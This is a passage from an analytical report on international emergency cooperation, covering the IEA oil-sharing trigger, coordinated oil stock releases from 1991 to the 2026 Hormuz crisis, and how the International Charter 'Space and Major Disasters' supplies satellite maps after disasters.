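The single-country trigger may apply instead when the loss is smaller. If C lost only 1 million barrels a day, the group's loss would be 5 per cent, too little for a general response. C would absorb a loss equal to 7 per cent of its own consumption, or 0.28 million barrels a day, and could claim the other 0.72 million. A would owe 0.45 million of this and B would owe 0.27 million. They could find the oil however they liked.

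A country can owe oil to others even when its own imports have fallen. GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* (1981) reproduces an example in which five countries lose 9 per cent of their combined supply. One of them, a large oil producer like the United States, loses 375,000 barrels a day of imports and must still give up another 128,000, because the countries that depend more on imports have lost a larger share of their supply. GAO concluded that the United States would have to divert oil to others in most disruptions and would benefit mainly if it were the target of an embargo. The State Department disputed part of this conclusion.

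The formula gives a country the right to buy oil at commercial prices, but someone still has to redirect tankers to deliver it. The agency expected oil companies to do most of this voluntarily, under limited legal protection, while its staff matched companies offering oil with companies that needed it. Governments would only order companies to deliver if the voluntary offers fell short.

### Sweden's request and the target of 1979

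Iran's oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978, during the revolution. Scott put the group's resulting shortfall in early 1979 at about half the 7 per cent trigger. The GAO auditors, however, reported that the data reaching the agency were too unreliable to establish with confidence whether a 7 per cent shortage existed.

Some members were in greater difficulty. In May 1979 Sweden, whose supply had fallen by more than 7 per cent, asked the Board to activate the single-country trigger. Too few members supported activation, and the Board sent the case back to the Secretariat for further study and talks with oil companies. The IEA's history, which runs to early 1995, records no other formal request for activation.

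The Secretariat attributed the Swedish shortage to a harsh winter, reduced deliveries from the Soviet Union, technical problems and price controls. According to GAO, it decided there was no real oil emergency and that Sweden could help itself, partly by raising its price ceilings. A ceiling below the world price gives companies a reason to sell oil elsewhere. By June several large companies were willing to consider helping, and the causes of the shortage were easing. The Board never had to make a final decision on whether Sweden was entitled to other members' oil.

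The outcome was defensible, because it would have been hard to ask other countries to give up oil while Swedish price controls were discouraging deliveries. But it also showed how much discretion the automatic system allowed. Sweden met the numerical condition, but without a finding it needed a favourable vote, which it could not get. In June 1980 the agency's Executive Director, Ulf Lantzke, wrote to members to clarify that losses counted if they came from embargoes, wars or major natural disasters, but not if they came from market fluctuations, strikes or the industry's ordinary operating problems, or would soon end without activation.

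The Board had already tried a less formal measure for the whole group. In March 1979 it agreed that members would reduce their demand on the world market by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5 per cent of their consumption. It described this as a political commitment without legal force and did not divide the cut among the members. Scott explained that governments were not yet ready to accept either a legal commitment or national ceilings.

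The target worked poorly. Oil prices roughly doubled during 1979. Because the target was not divided into national shares, no government had a specific amount to deliver, and officials struggled to measure how much oil each had saved. Some governments worked against the target. GAO noted that the United States temporarily subsidised imports of heating oil, although it had agreed in the IEA to reduce oil imports. In December ministers finally accepted an import ceiling for each country for 1980.

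The shortage was small enough to manage. The Secretariat later concluded, according to GAO, that stocks equal to about six days of consumption could have covered the shortfall in the first three months. Members had reserves many times that size. But the treaty tied their use to a loss of 7 per cent, and some countries' laws allowed a release only under the treaty. Meanwhile, companies and governments competed for cargoes, which pushed prices up further.

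War between Iran and Iraq removed about 4 million barrels a day from the market in the autumn of 1980. This time the members agreed to discourage unusual purchases and to draw down stocks. Prices on the spot market, where traders sell single cargoes, reached about $40 a barrel in December, but the worst was over by January 1981. The agency's appeals may have helped, but it is hard to say how much, because companies had full tanks that were expensive to finance, consumption was falling and some other producers had raised their output.

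### A flexible procedure that needs a decision

The two crises persuaded members that a loss well below 7 per cent could do serious economic damage. They considered a simplified sharing system for smaller losses but could not agree on measures that would start automatically. On 10 December 1981 they adopted a consultation procedure instead. In a disruption, the Executive Director consults governments, and the Board must meet promptly to decide whether to act. Its options include stock releases, cuts in demand, fuel switching and extra domestic production, but no member has to accept any of them in advance.

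The United States then pressed for earlier use of stocks. Releasing them puts oil on the market immediately, whereas a campaign to cut driving takes time and produces savings that are hard to measure. A visible release can also reassure buyers who might otherwise hoard. In July 1984 the Board adopted a second decision, creating the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM). Under CERM, the Board's chair calls a meeting when a significant loss of world oil supply has occurred or is imminent, whether or not it reaches the treaty's trigger. Countries willing to release stocks discuss how much each could contribute and for how long, and the Board makes an overall decision.

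All members accepted that they must help restore the balance between supply and demand by releasing stocks, taking other measures or both. The decision did not specify how much each would contribute, because members thought this would depend on the crisis. GAO called the decision an agreement on process and warned that it did not commit any country to release stocks. GAO saw value in flexibility but wanted more preparation. It suggested that each government identify the measures it would probably use and establish whether it had the legal power to order companies to release oil.

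The IEA's history acknowledges that CERM "in effect requires a political decision", so members gave up the treaty's protection against a Board that cannot agree. Under the treaty, sharing begins if members do nothing after a finding, but under CERM nobody releases any oil until members decide to act.

Members have nevertheless preferred the flexible route, including for the coordinated releases that began in 1991. Paterson and Fleming write that scholars disagree about whether members have ever formally activated CERM, because the line between official activation and informal coordination is blurred.

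### The case for abandoning the trigger, and for keeping it

*IEA's Weakening System*, a 1997 Oil & Gas Journal editorial, argued that the treaty's trigger might not work in any plausible emergency. In a functioning market, a country that loses one supplier bids for oil from another. The price rises everywhere, so consumption falls a little in many places and producers supply more. A disruption can therefore be very costly without any one country losing close to 7 per cent of its oil.

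The events of 1979 and 1980 mostly support this argument. If 2 million barrels a day was about 5 per cent of the members' consumption, the 7 per cent trigger was roughly 2.8 million. The war in 1980 removed more than that from world supply, but the group's own loss never approached the trigger because other producers and buyers outside the group absorbed part of the shortfall. Sweden did suffer a shortage, but price controls helped cause it.

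The argument is weaker for the group-wide triggers. A market only spreads a loss across countries, so a large enough disruption would still bring everyone's loss to 7 per cent. The argument also assumes that oil can go to the highest bidder. In a severe crisis governments might cap prices or ban exports, and a single country could then run short.

Poor data were a separate problem. In a 1980 exercise, oil "was lost" from the figures as the agency worked out who owed what to whom, and staff had to fill large gaps with estimates. One office in the US energy department had serious reservations about the system's readiness, but the department as a whole regarded the exercise as successful training. According to GAO, a 1983 test still had errors of about 1 per cent of the group's supply and up to 5 per cent for some members. A 1 per cent error could change the result for the whole group only in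 a borderline case, but a 5 per cent error could make a country that had lost 3 per cent of its oil appear to have lost 8 per cent and qualify for help.

The agency tried to improve its data with a new monthly questionnaire in 1981 but abandoned it in 1993 because the results were too poor. Its emergency questionnaires to companies and governments worked better, and the agency judged them a success in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91.

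The agency kept the treaty system for several reasons. Stock releases might not be enough in a very severe disruption, and formal sharing would then be the last resort. The treaty also provides much of what the flexible procedure uses, including the reserves, the plans to cut demand, the emergency data and trained staff. Officials believed that readiness to share oil might deter producers from another embargo, though according to the IEA's history nobody can verify this.

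Of these reasons, the one about shared preparations is the best supported, because members used their reserves and data in crises that never reached the trigger. This supports keeping the treaty's standing duties, but it does not show that members would share oil. The editorial predicted that the agency would hesitate because some members might refuse to give up oil under pressure, and it proposed dropping the sharing requirement and releasing stocks in response to market signals. A price trigger would be closer to the harm that members want to prevent, but prices also jump on rumours, so someone would still have to judge whether a rise reflected a real loss of supply.

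In February 1995, members compromised by leaving the treaty unchanged but agreeing that the Board would normally consider stock releases and cuts in demand before oil sharing. They also told the Secretariat to account for planned releases when reporting whether a supply loss had reached the trigger. A large enough release could therefore prevent the finding that would start the automatic response.

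## How coordinated oil releases have worked, from 1991 to 2026

IEA members have jointly released emergency oil six times: in 1991, 2005 and 2011, twice in 2022, and in 2026. Each time, governments decided afresh under the flexible procedure rather than using the treaty's 7 per cent trigger. The 2026 release, by far the largest, followed a war that stopped most tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf.

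### From assessment to delivery

The IEA (2012) set out the procedure in an information pamphlet, and members followed the same outline in 2026:

1. The agency's staff estimate how much oil the market has lost or could lose, and for how long. They also ask producer governments how much extra oil they can supply quickly.
2. The Executive Director consults the Governing Board and advises it on whether to act. This can take as little as 24 hours.
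3. The Board decides on a joint response.
4. Each member takes a share, generally in proportion to its part of the members' total oil consumption.
5. Each government chooses how to deliver its share.

Oil company experts advise the agency throughout, including while members carry out the decision.

A government with public stocks can sell oil by tender or lend it to companies. A government that relies on obligated industry stocks temporarily lowers the amount that companies must hold. Industry stocks are already in the supply chain, so they can reach customers quickly. But public stocks give the government more control, because a lower obligation only allows companies to sell, and a company that expects prices to rise may prefer to keep its oil.

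By 2012 the agency thought extra production and fuel switching had become less useful alternatives to stock releases, because few members had spare wells or power stations that could switch from oil to other fuels.

Releases are meant to offset physical shortages, so high prices alone do not trigger them. The agency weighs the size of a loss, how long it will last and what other producers can replace, so nobody can predict a release from size alone. Members released nothing when a strike in Venezuela removed 2.6 million barrels a day at its peak in 2002–03, or when the war in Iraq then removed 2.3 million. They did act over smaller losses in 2005 and 2011.

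Between emergencies, the agency runs exercises every two years, and officials from member countries review each other's preparations every few years. The agency also publishes each member's stocks monthly, in days of net imports, so anyone can check whether a country holds the oil it promised, which is much easier than checking on a team of radiation specialists.

### Five releases before 2026

| Release | Cause | Volume agreed | Result |
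|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the Gulf War; peak loss of 4.3 million barrels a day | 2.5 million barrels a day, including savings in demand | Oil prices fell by about a third in one day; the US government sold about 17 million barrels |
| September 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita; peak loss of 1.5 million barrels a day | 60 million barrels | The US government sold about 11 million barrels |
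| June 2011 | War in Libya; peak loss of 1.6 million barrels a day | 60 million barrels | Extra oil until OPEC producers raised supply in the third quarter |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the expected loss of Russian oil | 62.7 million barrels | Members agreed on a second release a month later |
| April 2022 | The same | 120 million barrels | Delivery over about six months, alongside further American sales |

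The figures for the American sales in 1991 and 2005 come from Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). Each sale was only a few per cent of the US reserve, so neither tested how long members could keep a large release going.

The results are hard to attribute to the releases. The 1991 release began just as the American-led coalition started its air campaign, and traders were reacting to both, so the price drop is weak evidence of the effect of either. The favourable assessment of the 2011 release comes from the IEA itself.

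The Libyan case shows how members can divide the work. All 28 members at the time agreed to act, but eight of the larger ones supplied all 60 million barrels. About 38 million came from public stocks and 22 million from reducing the stocks that companies were required to hold. Small members could support the decision without arranging tiny sales of their own.

### The decision of 11 March 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February. Eleven days later, on 11 March, all 32 IEA members agreed to make 400 million barrels of oil available. This political decision was faster than the treaty's automatic procedure, which was designed to avoid the need for one and can take 23 days. Members had unusually little to argue about, because the cause was obvious and the loss of supply enormous.

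Governments sent the agency their plans within days. In its first regional summary, the IEA (2026) counted about 412 million barrels in those plans as of 15 March. Members in Asia and Oceania could start releasing oil immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas would start at the end of March. This order suited the emergency because most Gulf oil normally goes to Asia, where shortages appeared first.

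The pledges then rose to 426 million barrels, according to a country table from the IEA (2026). About 280 million were to come from public stocks, 119 million from stocks that governments require industry to hold, and 28 million from extra production.

| Country | Pledge (million barrels) | Planned source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | Public stocks |
| Japan | 79.8 | 54.0 public stocks, 25.8 industry stocks |
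| Canada | 23.6 | Extra production |
| South Korea | 22.5 | Not yet specified |
| Germany | 19.5 | Public stocks |
| France | 14.6 | Not yet specified |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | Industry stocks |
| 23 other members | 80.0 | Mixed |
| Total | 426 | |

The United States and Japan together pledged 59 per cent of the total. Japan pledged nearly half as much as the United States, although the United States uses about six times as much oil, so members followed the consumption rule only loosely. Slovakia and Switzerland do not appear in the table. These uneven contributions did little harm, because oil is a sum task, where the result depends on the combined total.

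Canada and Mexico pledged to increase production instead of releasing stocks. Those barrels are as useful as any others once they arrive, but it is harder to show that they are extra, because high prices give oil companies a strong reason to produce more even without a pledge.

### What the release could replace

Before the war, about 20 million barrels a day passed through Hormuz. From March to May the average was 2.7 million, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). The coordinated release added 2.5 million barrels a day in May, about a seventh of the drop in traffic. The whole 400 million barrels would have covered that drop for only 23 days.

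However, the market lost less oil than the drop in traffic suggests, because Gulf producers rerouted some of their oil. Saudi Arabia used its pipeline to the Red Sea port of Yanbu, where exports rose from 2 million barrels a day before the war to more than 5 million in early June. Only the increase of about 3 million replaced lost supply, since the first 2 million were already reaching the market.

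The United Arab Emirates can export 1.8 million barrels a day through a pipeline to Fujairah, a port outside the strait. From April it also sent more tankers along the Omani coast with their tracking signals off. Its total exports recovered from 1.9 million barrels a day in March to 4.3 million in early June, almost 85 per cent of their pre-war level. Producers in the Americas and elsewhere also shipped more.

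World production gives a better idea of the net loss. From March to September it averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to IEA figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). The flow in May was just under a third of that loss. The comparison is rough, because production had been growing before the war and would probably have kept growing in 2026 without it.

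The main changes on each side were as follows.

| Change | Million barrels a day | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in traffic through Hormuz | 17.3 | March–May average, against pre-war level |
| Increase in Saudi exports from Yanbu | More than 3 | Pre-war to early June |
| Coordinated emergency release | 2.5 | May |
| Fall in world oil stocks | 3.8 | Average from the start of the war to June |
| Fall in world oil demand | Almost 5 | Second quarter, against a year earlier |
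| Fall in China's crude imports | 4.6 | February to May |

These figures overlap, so adding them would count some barrels twice. Emergency oil is part of world stocks, for example, and lower Chinese demand is part of lower world demand.

### Slow delivery and a second promise

Members released oil at a high rate in May but did not sustain it. By 7 October they had released about 325 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). That is an average of about 1.5 million barrels a day since the March decision. At the May rate, members would have released 400 million barrels in 160 days and finished in August.

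Some governments had released more than they had pledged, while others, including the United States, still had oil to deliver. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reported that the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency crude oil, held about 284 million barrels in early October and was on course to hold about 243 million after the last deliveries. The United States therefore accounted for about 40 million of the roughly 100 million barrels still to be delivered.

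On 2 October the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, announced a release of 100 million barrels through the IEA over four months. They promised to deliver much of the diesel in the first 20 days. A document described in Euronews' *G7's 100-million-barrel pledge tied to March oil release* (2026) shows that the aim was to complete the March release, although the announcement sounded like a new contribution. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan also interpreted the IEA's own decision a few days later as a move to complete the March release.

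The IEA's members made that decision on 7 October, agreeing to finish the March release as soon as possible and to put diesel first where they could. Four days later, Executive Director Fatih Birol wrote to all member governments. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*, he urged those with unfinished pledges to speed up and asked every member, including those that had finished, whether it could release more diesel.

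On 15 October, the Governing Board confirmed that members had released about 330 million barrels and would release about 100 million more, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The new total of about 430 million exceeded the original 400 million but was hardly more than the 426 million in the agency's earlier country table. The useful part of the decision was the faster schedule, which included more than 20 million barrels of diesel but still allowed for "national circumstances".

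Faster delivery took a while to show in the US figures. The US reserve fell by only 0.3 million barrels in the week to 16 October, when the Board met, and still held 282.2 million at the end of the month, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve fall to lowest level* (2026). Withdrawals then picked up, and the reserve fell by almost 12 million barrels in four weeks, to 270.5 million by 27 November, according to federal data reported in Jeles's *US strategic petroleum reserve nears 1982 record low amid global oil-market pressures* (2026).

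In mid-November the IEA said that 71 million barrels would reach the market by the end of February 2027, including 15 million of diesel, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). If the total has not changed, members delivered about 30 million barrels in the month after the Board meeting. The last barrels will arrive almost a year after governments agreed to release them, and a few weeks later than the G7's four-month plan implied.

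The agency can decide on a release within a day, but national governments set the pace of delivery. Some delay is reasonable, because a country that empties its tanks at once has nothing left if the crisis continues. But the October meetings suggest that members thought delivery had become too slow.

### Plenty of crude, too little diesel

Of the 426 million barrels pledged, 301 million were crude oil and 125 million were refined products such as diesel and jet fuel. The American pledge was entirely crude. European members offered mostly products because they hold much of their emergency oil in that form.

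Drivers and farmers can't use crude until a refinery has processed it. The wars in Iran and Ukraine damaged refineries and disrupted tanker traffic, and by October diesel prices had reached records in many markets (Abnett and Hansen, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, 2026). Another crude release could do little to lower diesel prices, at least in the short run. IEA members still had more than 200 million barrels of diesel in public stocks, so part of the problem was their reluctance to release it before winter. At the end of October, EU countries pledged 20.5 million barrels of diesel (Euronews, *EU countries pledge 20.5mn diesel barrels as winter supply fears grow*, 2026).

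Crude and diesel prices diverged as Gulf exports recovered. From early October to mid-November, North Sea crude fell by 32 per cent, from $136 to about $93 a barrel, while European diesel fell by only 11 per cent, according to Times of Oman's *Global oil market to return to surplus in Q4 2026* (2026). Diesel still cost close to $180 a barrel, about 77 per cent more than before the war.

The shortage also strained cooperation among members. President Donald Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports if other countries did not put more diesel on the market. The United States had been shipping record amounts of crude and petroleum products that year, so a ban could have deprived its allies of more fuel than the release was giving them. At their October meeting, the leaders of the G7, which includes seven of the IEA's 32 members, reaffirmed that they would not restrict energy exports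 among themselves.

If one member keeps its fuel at home while others release their stocks, the others have reason to stop. The threat to do so could have been reason enough, although it may also have pushed some governments to act sooner. The country that made the threat had the largest pledge and still had 40 million barrels of it left to release.

### What the release achieved

In its June review, the IEA credited the release, along with commercial stocks, other suppliers and new shipping routes, with preventing a much sharper fall in oil use. That is plausible, but the IEA was judging a release it had coordinated.

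Prices alone can't establish whether the release worked, because they might have gone higher without it. North Sea crude reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, more than three weeks after members announced the release. It then eased, which the IEA attributed to falling demand and hopes of an agreement to reopen the strait. The United States and Iran reached such an agreement in June, but attacks on tankers continued, and the price was back up to $136 in early October, when members had already delivered four fifths of the original pledge. The release was therefore too small to control the price while the strait remained mostly closed.

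The release averaged 1.5 million barrels a day, about a fifth of the 8 million barrels a day by which world production had fallen. By that measure, it helped substantially, but most of the adjustment came from elsewhere.

Commercial stocks were another source. The world entered the crisis with 8.2 billion barrels in storage after a year of excess supply. Owners sold from storage as prices rose, and would have done so without any coordination.

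It is hard to say how much of the fall in stocks was emergency oil. The stocks the IEA can observe were 462 million barrels lower at the end of October than when the war began, according to *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (Cui, 2026). They had risen by 52 million that month, so the fall by the end of September was about 514 million. Emergency oil could account for more than half of that. But some released barrels may have moved from a government's tanks to a company's without reaching a consumer, and estimates of the total fall vary widely. The data firm Kpler puts it at about 370 million barrels since early March, while Amin Nasser, head of the oil company Saudi Aramco, estimated in October that the world had drawn more than a billion.

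Lower demand closed much of the remaining gap. World oil use was 5 million barrels a day below the previous year's level in the second quarter and 3.8 million below it in the third. Some people drove less or used fuel more efficiently, but others, especially in Asia, could not afford or obtain what they needed. A larger or faster release might have spared them some of this hardship.

According to the IEA, the largest adjustment by a single country came from China, which is not a member of the agency. Between February and May, China cut its crude imports by 40 per cent, or 4.6 million barrels a day, nearly twice the rate at which the coordinated release supplied oil in May. It could do this because it had stockpiled large amounts of oil in the months before the war, and because its refiners and consumers used less. Had China kept buying at its earlier rate, other importers would have had to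 compete with it for the same cargoes. An AI mechanism that leaves out a major state could likewise find its response undermined by what that state does.

The release probably helped most in the spring, when Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were still rerouting exports and Asian importers needed oil quickly. Birol repeatedly described it as a short-term measure and said only reopening the strait would end the shortage. By November, supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, mainly because Gulf exports had recovered to within 26 per cent of their pre-war level.

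### Smaller reserves for the next crisis

In 2012 the IEA calculated that its members' public stocks, then 1.5 billion barrels, could supply 4 million barrels a day for a year. It concluded that public stocks and the stocks governments require industry to hold were enough for the largest disruption recorded up to then. The 2026 loss was about twice that 4 million barrels a day. Members started with a little more than 1.2 billion barrels of public stocks and had about 1.1 billion left in October.

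The US reserve is now close to its lowest level since 1982, and analysts expect it to fall to around 240 million barrels. Andy Lipow, an oil consultant, believes it is approaching its minimum operating level. The oil is stored in underground salt caverns. Very low levels could damage the caverns, and withdrawals may slow as they empty. The reserve also has no target size, a problem the GAO raised in a 2026 report.

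Refilling the stocks will be expensive while crude costs about $22 a barrel more than before the war. The United States, which pledged 40 per cent of the release, has no treaty duty to replace any of it, because the treaty's requirement to hold 90 days of stocks is based on net imports and the country now exports more oil than it imports.

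## How the space Charter turns a phone call into satellite maps

Space agencies give up less in an emergency than oil-importing governments do, because a satellite can be used again and a barrel of oil can't. They also respond far more often. Under the International Charter "Space and Major Disasters", they provided images for 85 disasters in 52 countries in 2024, a record at the time, according to the Charter's *Annual Report 2024*. IEA members have released oil together six times in 35 years.

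### An agreement among agencies

The Charter grew out of a United Nations conference on outer space in July 1999. Many agencies already had satellites that could observe a disaster, but they rarely coordinated them for relief work. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, signed the Charter on 20 June 2000, according to ESA's *European space systems support management of natural and technological disasters* (2000). The Canadian Space Agency joined that year, and the service began on 1 November, according to the Charter's *1,000 activations for the International Charter*.

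The Charter's parties are space agencies and satellite operators, not states, and it needed only two signatures to take effect. Under the *Text of the Charter* (2000), members cooperate voluntarily, with "no funds being exchanged between them". Each pays for its own satellites and staff, and for a share of the common costs. Members promise only their "best endeavours", so an agency whose satellite is in the wrong orbit can send nothing without breaking its promise. Any member can leave with 180 days' notice.

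The Charter has had 17 members since 2018:

- **Europe:** ESA, the weather-satellite organisation EUMETSAT, and the French, German and British agencies
- **Americas:** two United States agencies, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Geological Survey (USGS), and the agencies of Canada, Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela
- **Asia:** the agencies of India, Japan, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates
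- **Russia:** Roscosmos

China signed the Charter in May 2007, which opened its image archives and future satellites to disaster authorities, according to *China joins space data disaster charter* (2007). A new member must add significantly to what the others can already do, and all existing members must approve it. Pakistan's space agency has applied, and the Board was assessing the application in April 2026, according to a newsletter from the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters (2026). As an existing member, India could veto the application.

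Every member has a seat on the Board, and an Executive Secretariat runs the service. Members take turns leading for six months each instead of setting up a permanent headquarters. The lead agency oversees operations, administration and outside relations, and appoints a larger team for its term, according to the Charter's *CNES leads the International Charter*. France led from October 2025 to April 2026, followed by a joint term for ESA and the Emirates.

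More than 270 satellites now contribute, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *5 Things to Know About the International Charter Space and Major Disasters* (2026). Many belong to companies that are not members. In 2024 American commercial satellites supplied 16,269 of the 28,359 images, or 57 per cent. Images differ too much in size and detail for these counts to measure each satellite's usefulness, but they show how much an arrangement among 17 agencies relies on firms in one country.

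### From the call to the map

On 2 November 2025 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck near Mazar-e Sharif in northern Afghanistan. Early reports counted 20 dead and 400 injured. The next day, in the Charter's 1,000th activation, the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) asked for images to identify the affected areas and support search and rescue.

Each request goes through the same chain, which the Charter's *Charter Activation Process* sets out:

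1. An Authorized User telephones a confidential number and submits a form. According to USGS's *Activation Process*, the request must give a contact person, the type of event, its date and the exact area, all in English.
2. The On-Duty Operator, available around the clock, checks the caller's identity and makes sure the form is complete.
3. The Emergency On-Call Officer studies the request, identifies the most suitable satellites that can deliver soonest, and sends orders to the agencies that control them.
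4. The agencies direct their satellites to the area if they can.
5. A Project Manager finds out what the user needs, asks for more images if necessary and oversees the maps.
6. A mapping specialist, whom the Charter calls a value adder, compares images from before and after the disaster and marks flooded land, burnt areas or damaged buildings.
7. The maps go to the end user, such as a rescue service, free of charge.

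The on-call officer plans each response from a scenario that the Secretariat has prepared for that type of disaster and the Board has approved in advance. The right choice of satellite depends on the weather as well as the disaster, because optical satellites show buildings and roads clearly but cannot take images through cloud, while radar works through cloud and at night.

The Charter's software has recorded most of these steps automatically since 2018. The figures below are for 2024, except the usual time to closure, which comes from the Charter's *Voices from the Ground*.

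| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| On-call officer acknowledges the request | From 3 minutes to 4.1 hours after the operator approves it |
| Orders reach the satellite agencies | About 2 hours after the call, on average |
| First image taken after the disaster arrives | Within 6 hours in 13 activations, and within a day in another 15 |
| First map reaches the user | Within a day in 10 activations; most often within 4 days |
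| Activation closes | Usually within 30 days |
| Project Manager reports | Due within 45 days, but often late |

Only a third of the 85 activations produced a new image within a day. The times for the maps are less certain because Project Managers often leave the delivery time blank, and the true delays may be longer.

The Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters* gives a much better figure. It says the first image taken after the disaster arrived within two hours in 90 per cent of cases, in a year with 63 activations, which matches 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 record, when officers typically needed about two hours just to send the orders. The Canadian figure may include pictures that the Charter's software finds automatically in a European catalogue. That catalogue supplied the first image in 77 of the 85 activations in 2024, but the software searches it for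 archived scenes, which are useful mainly for comparison.

Much of the delay comes after the orders go out. A satellite has to pass over the area, and the Charter's annual report describes a regular gap of 6 to 12 hours before images start to arrive. The mapping specialist must then find the useful ones. Sandro Martinis, who makes maps at the German Aerospace Center, says that a large activation can bring more than 1,000 images and it usually takes several hours to extract the important information. Images too coarse to show the damage add to the work.

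The average activation in 2024 brought about 330 images. The two earthquake activations in Japan and Vanuatu brought slightly fewer, about 280 each (559 in total). After the Afghan earthquake, UNOSAT made the maps itself. One map compared a 2023 picture from the American satellite WorldView-2 with a new one from the French Pléiades satellites and showed little visible damage. This was still useful to people deciding where to search, although a building with cracked walls can look intact from above.

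Users can lose more time before they call than the operator and the on-call officer take to handle the request, and faster satellites can't recover that time. In July 2024, India requested images on the same day as a landslide that killed 378 people. That May, the request for images of deadly floods in Afghanistan came three days after the date given for the floods in EM-DAT, an international disaster database.

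Mundane problems briefly delayed two activations. After an oil spill in Trinidad and Tobago, the user asked for images of a very large area and then did not answer the telephone. After a flood in Colombia, the software failed to create the order form for one of the satellites. In all the other activations, the on-call officers finished their work within half a day.

### Which disasters qualify

The Charter defines a disaster as a situation of great distress, involving loss of life or large-scale damage to property, caused by a natural event or a technological accident. This includes oil spills and radioactive pollution. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so deciding whether to call requires judgement. Members do not vote before the response starts.

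*International Charter Space and Major Disasters*, by UN-SPIDER, the United Nations programme that helps countries use satellite data in disasters, lists further conditions. The disaster must develop quickly, and the request must come during the emergency phase, no more than ten days after the disaster. Members may also refuse a request if they think other kinds of help would be more suitable.

Refusals seem to be rare. Of the 89 calls in 2024, 85 became activations. The Charter combined one with another call about the same storm, and users withdrew the other three. One of the withdrawn calls was a duplicate, and another was a mistake that the user withdrew "after clarification". Such conversations may spare the Charter some formal refusals. Training probably helps too, because Authorized Users learn which emergencies qualify before they can make a request. Accepting a doubtful case also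 takes only some satellite time and a few days of staff work.

The third withdrawn call was about a storm approaching the Dominican Republic. The user had asked for images in advance and cancelled when the storm changed course. The Charter's definition of a crisis includes the period immediately before a disaster, so agencies can prepare their satellites while a hurricane is still at sea.

Droughts do not qualify, because they develop slowly and ordinary satellite monitoring can follow them. Long floods are harder to classify. EM-DAT dates Kenya's 2024 floods from 24 March, and the Charter accepted a request for them on 30 April. It dates Chad's from 1 August, and the Charter accepted that request on 26 August. A new surge of water can turn a long flood into a fresh emergency, so both decisions may have complied with the ten-day rule, but they suggest that officials interpret it generously.

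The Charter also excludes acts of war and refugee crises, but countries at war can still receive images. In 2024 the agencies provided them for floods in Sudan and, in November, for a flood in Gaza. They also responded to an oil spill off Yemen on 28 February that year. The oil probably came from the cargo ship *Rubymar*, which a Houthi missile had hit ten days earlier. If so, an act of war caused the spill, but the Charter still covered it as pollution.

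Classifying an emergency by its physical effects lets the agencies help without deciding who is to blame, and probably makes it easier for agencies of rival governments to work together. But a detailed image of a flooded street in a war zone also shows everything else visible there. Users promise to use the information only for purposes agreed with the Secretariat, but the Charter usually publishes the finished maps on its website, where people who have made no such promise can see them.

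Users must also promise not to sue the members over injury, damage or financial loss resulting from the members' actions or failure to act. This promise is easier to accept than the liability rules for nuclear assistance, which many governments reject, because the space agencies send pictures rather than crews and equipment.

### How more countries gained access

At first, if a country's space agency was not a Charter member, its disaster authority had to go through a rescue, civil protection or security body in a member's country. A government without such a contact could easily go without the Charter's help.

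Requests can also go through the United Nations, whose Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) became a cooperating body in 2003 and can activate the Charter for others. UNOOSA has since submitted more than 150 requests, according to the Charter's *Global Reach*. UNOSAT can do the same for relief agencies such as the World Food Programme.

Asian countries have had a regional route to the Charter since 2010. Sentinel Asia, a network of 108 organisations in 30 countries and regions, runs its own satellite response and passes some cases to the Charter through the Asian Disaster Reduction Center in Japan. In 2024 it handled 88 emergencies and passed 16 of them to the Charter. The network also provides Project Managers and mapping specialists for those cases.

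On 19 September 2012 the members adopted universal access, which lets any national disaster authority apply to become an Authorized User, whether or not its country has satellites. The authority must register, attend training and complete a simulated activation. By September 2025 the Charter had 107 Authorized Users in 96 countries, and Libya and Kyrgyzstan joined in the following months.

The requests in 2024 came through four routes:

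| Who made the request | Activations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized User, for its own country | 41 | 48% |
| United Nations bodies | 26 | 31% |
| Asian Disaster Reduction Center, for Sentinel Asia | 16 | 19% |
| Authorized User, for another country | 2 | 2% |

Universal access has largely replaced the system of asking through a partner. Authorized Users made 18 requests for other countries in 2007, but only four in total from 2021 to 2024. New Zealand made the two requests in 2024, for Samoa and Papua New Guinea. Armenia and the Cayman Islands made their own requests for the first time that year.

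Intermediaries still matter most in the deadliest disasters. The Charter responded to 17 of the 50 deadliest disasters of 2024. The affected country's own Authorized User made the request in only four of them, while UNOSAT made seven requests and the Asian centre made six. The Charter's *Strengthening Global Disaster Response* explains that some national authorities lack the technical skills, money or institutions to obtain satellite data and use it well. Giving them a telephone number and a password does not solve that problem, so the Charter and its UN partners also run courses, including one in Nairobi in February 2026 for 59 people from eight African countries.

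### Uneven use and late maps

The Charter's coverage is patchy. In 2024 it responded to only 9.6 per cent of the 393 natural disasters recorded in EM-DAT, partly by design, because the service is for major emergencies. It responded to 17 of the 50 deadliest, and those 17 accounted for more than half of the deaths among the 50. It also responded to all 18 of the deadliest natural disasters between 2009 and 2024, from the Haiti earthquake of 2010 to the Libyan floods of 2023.

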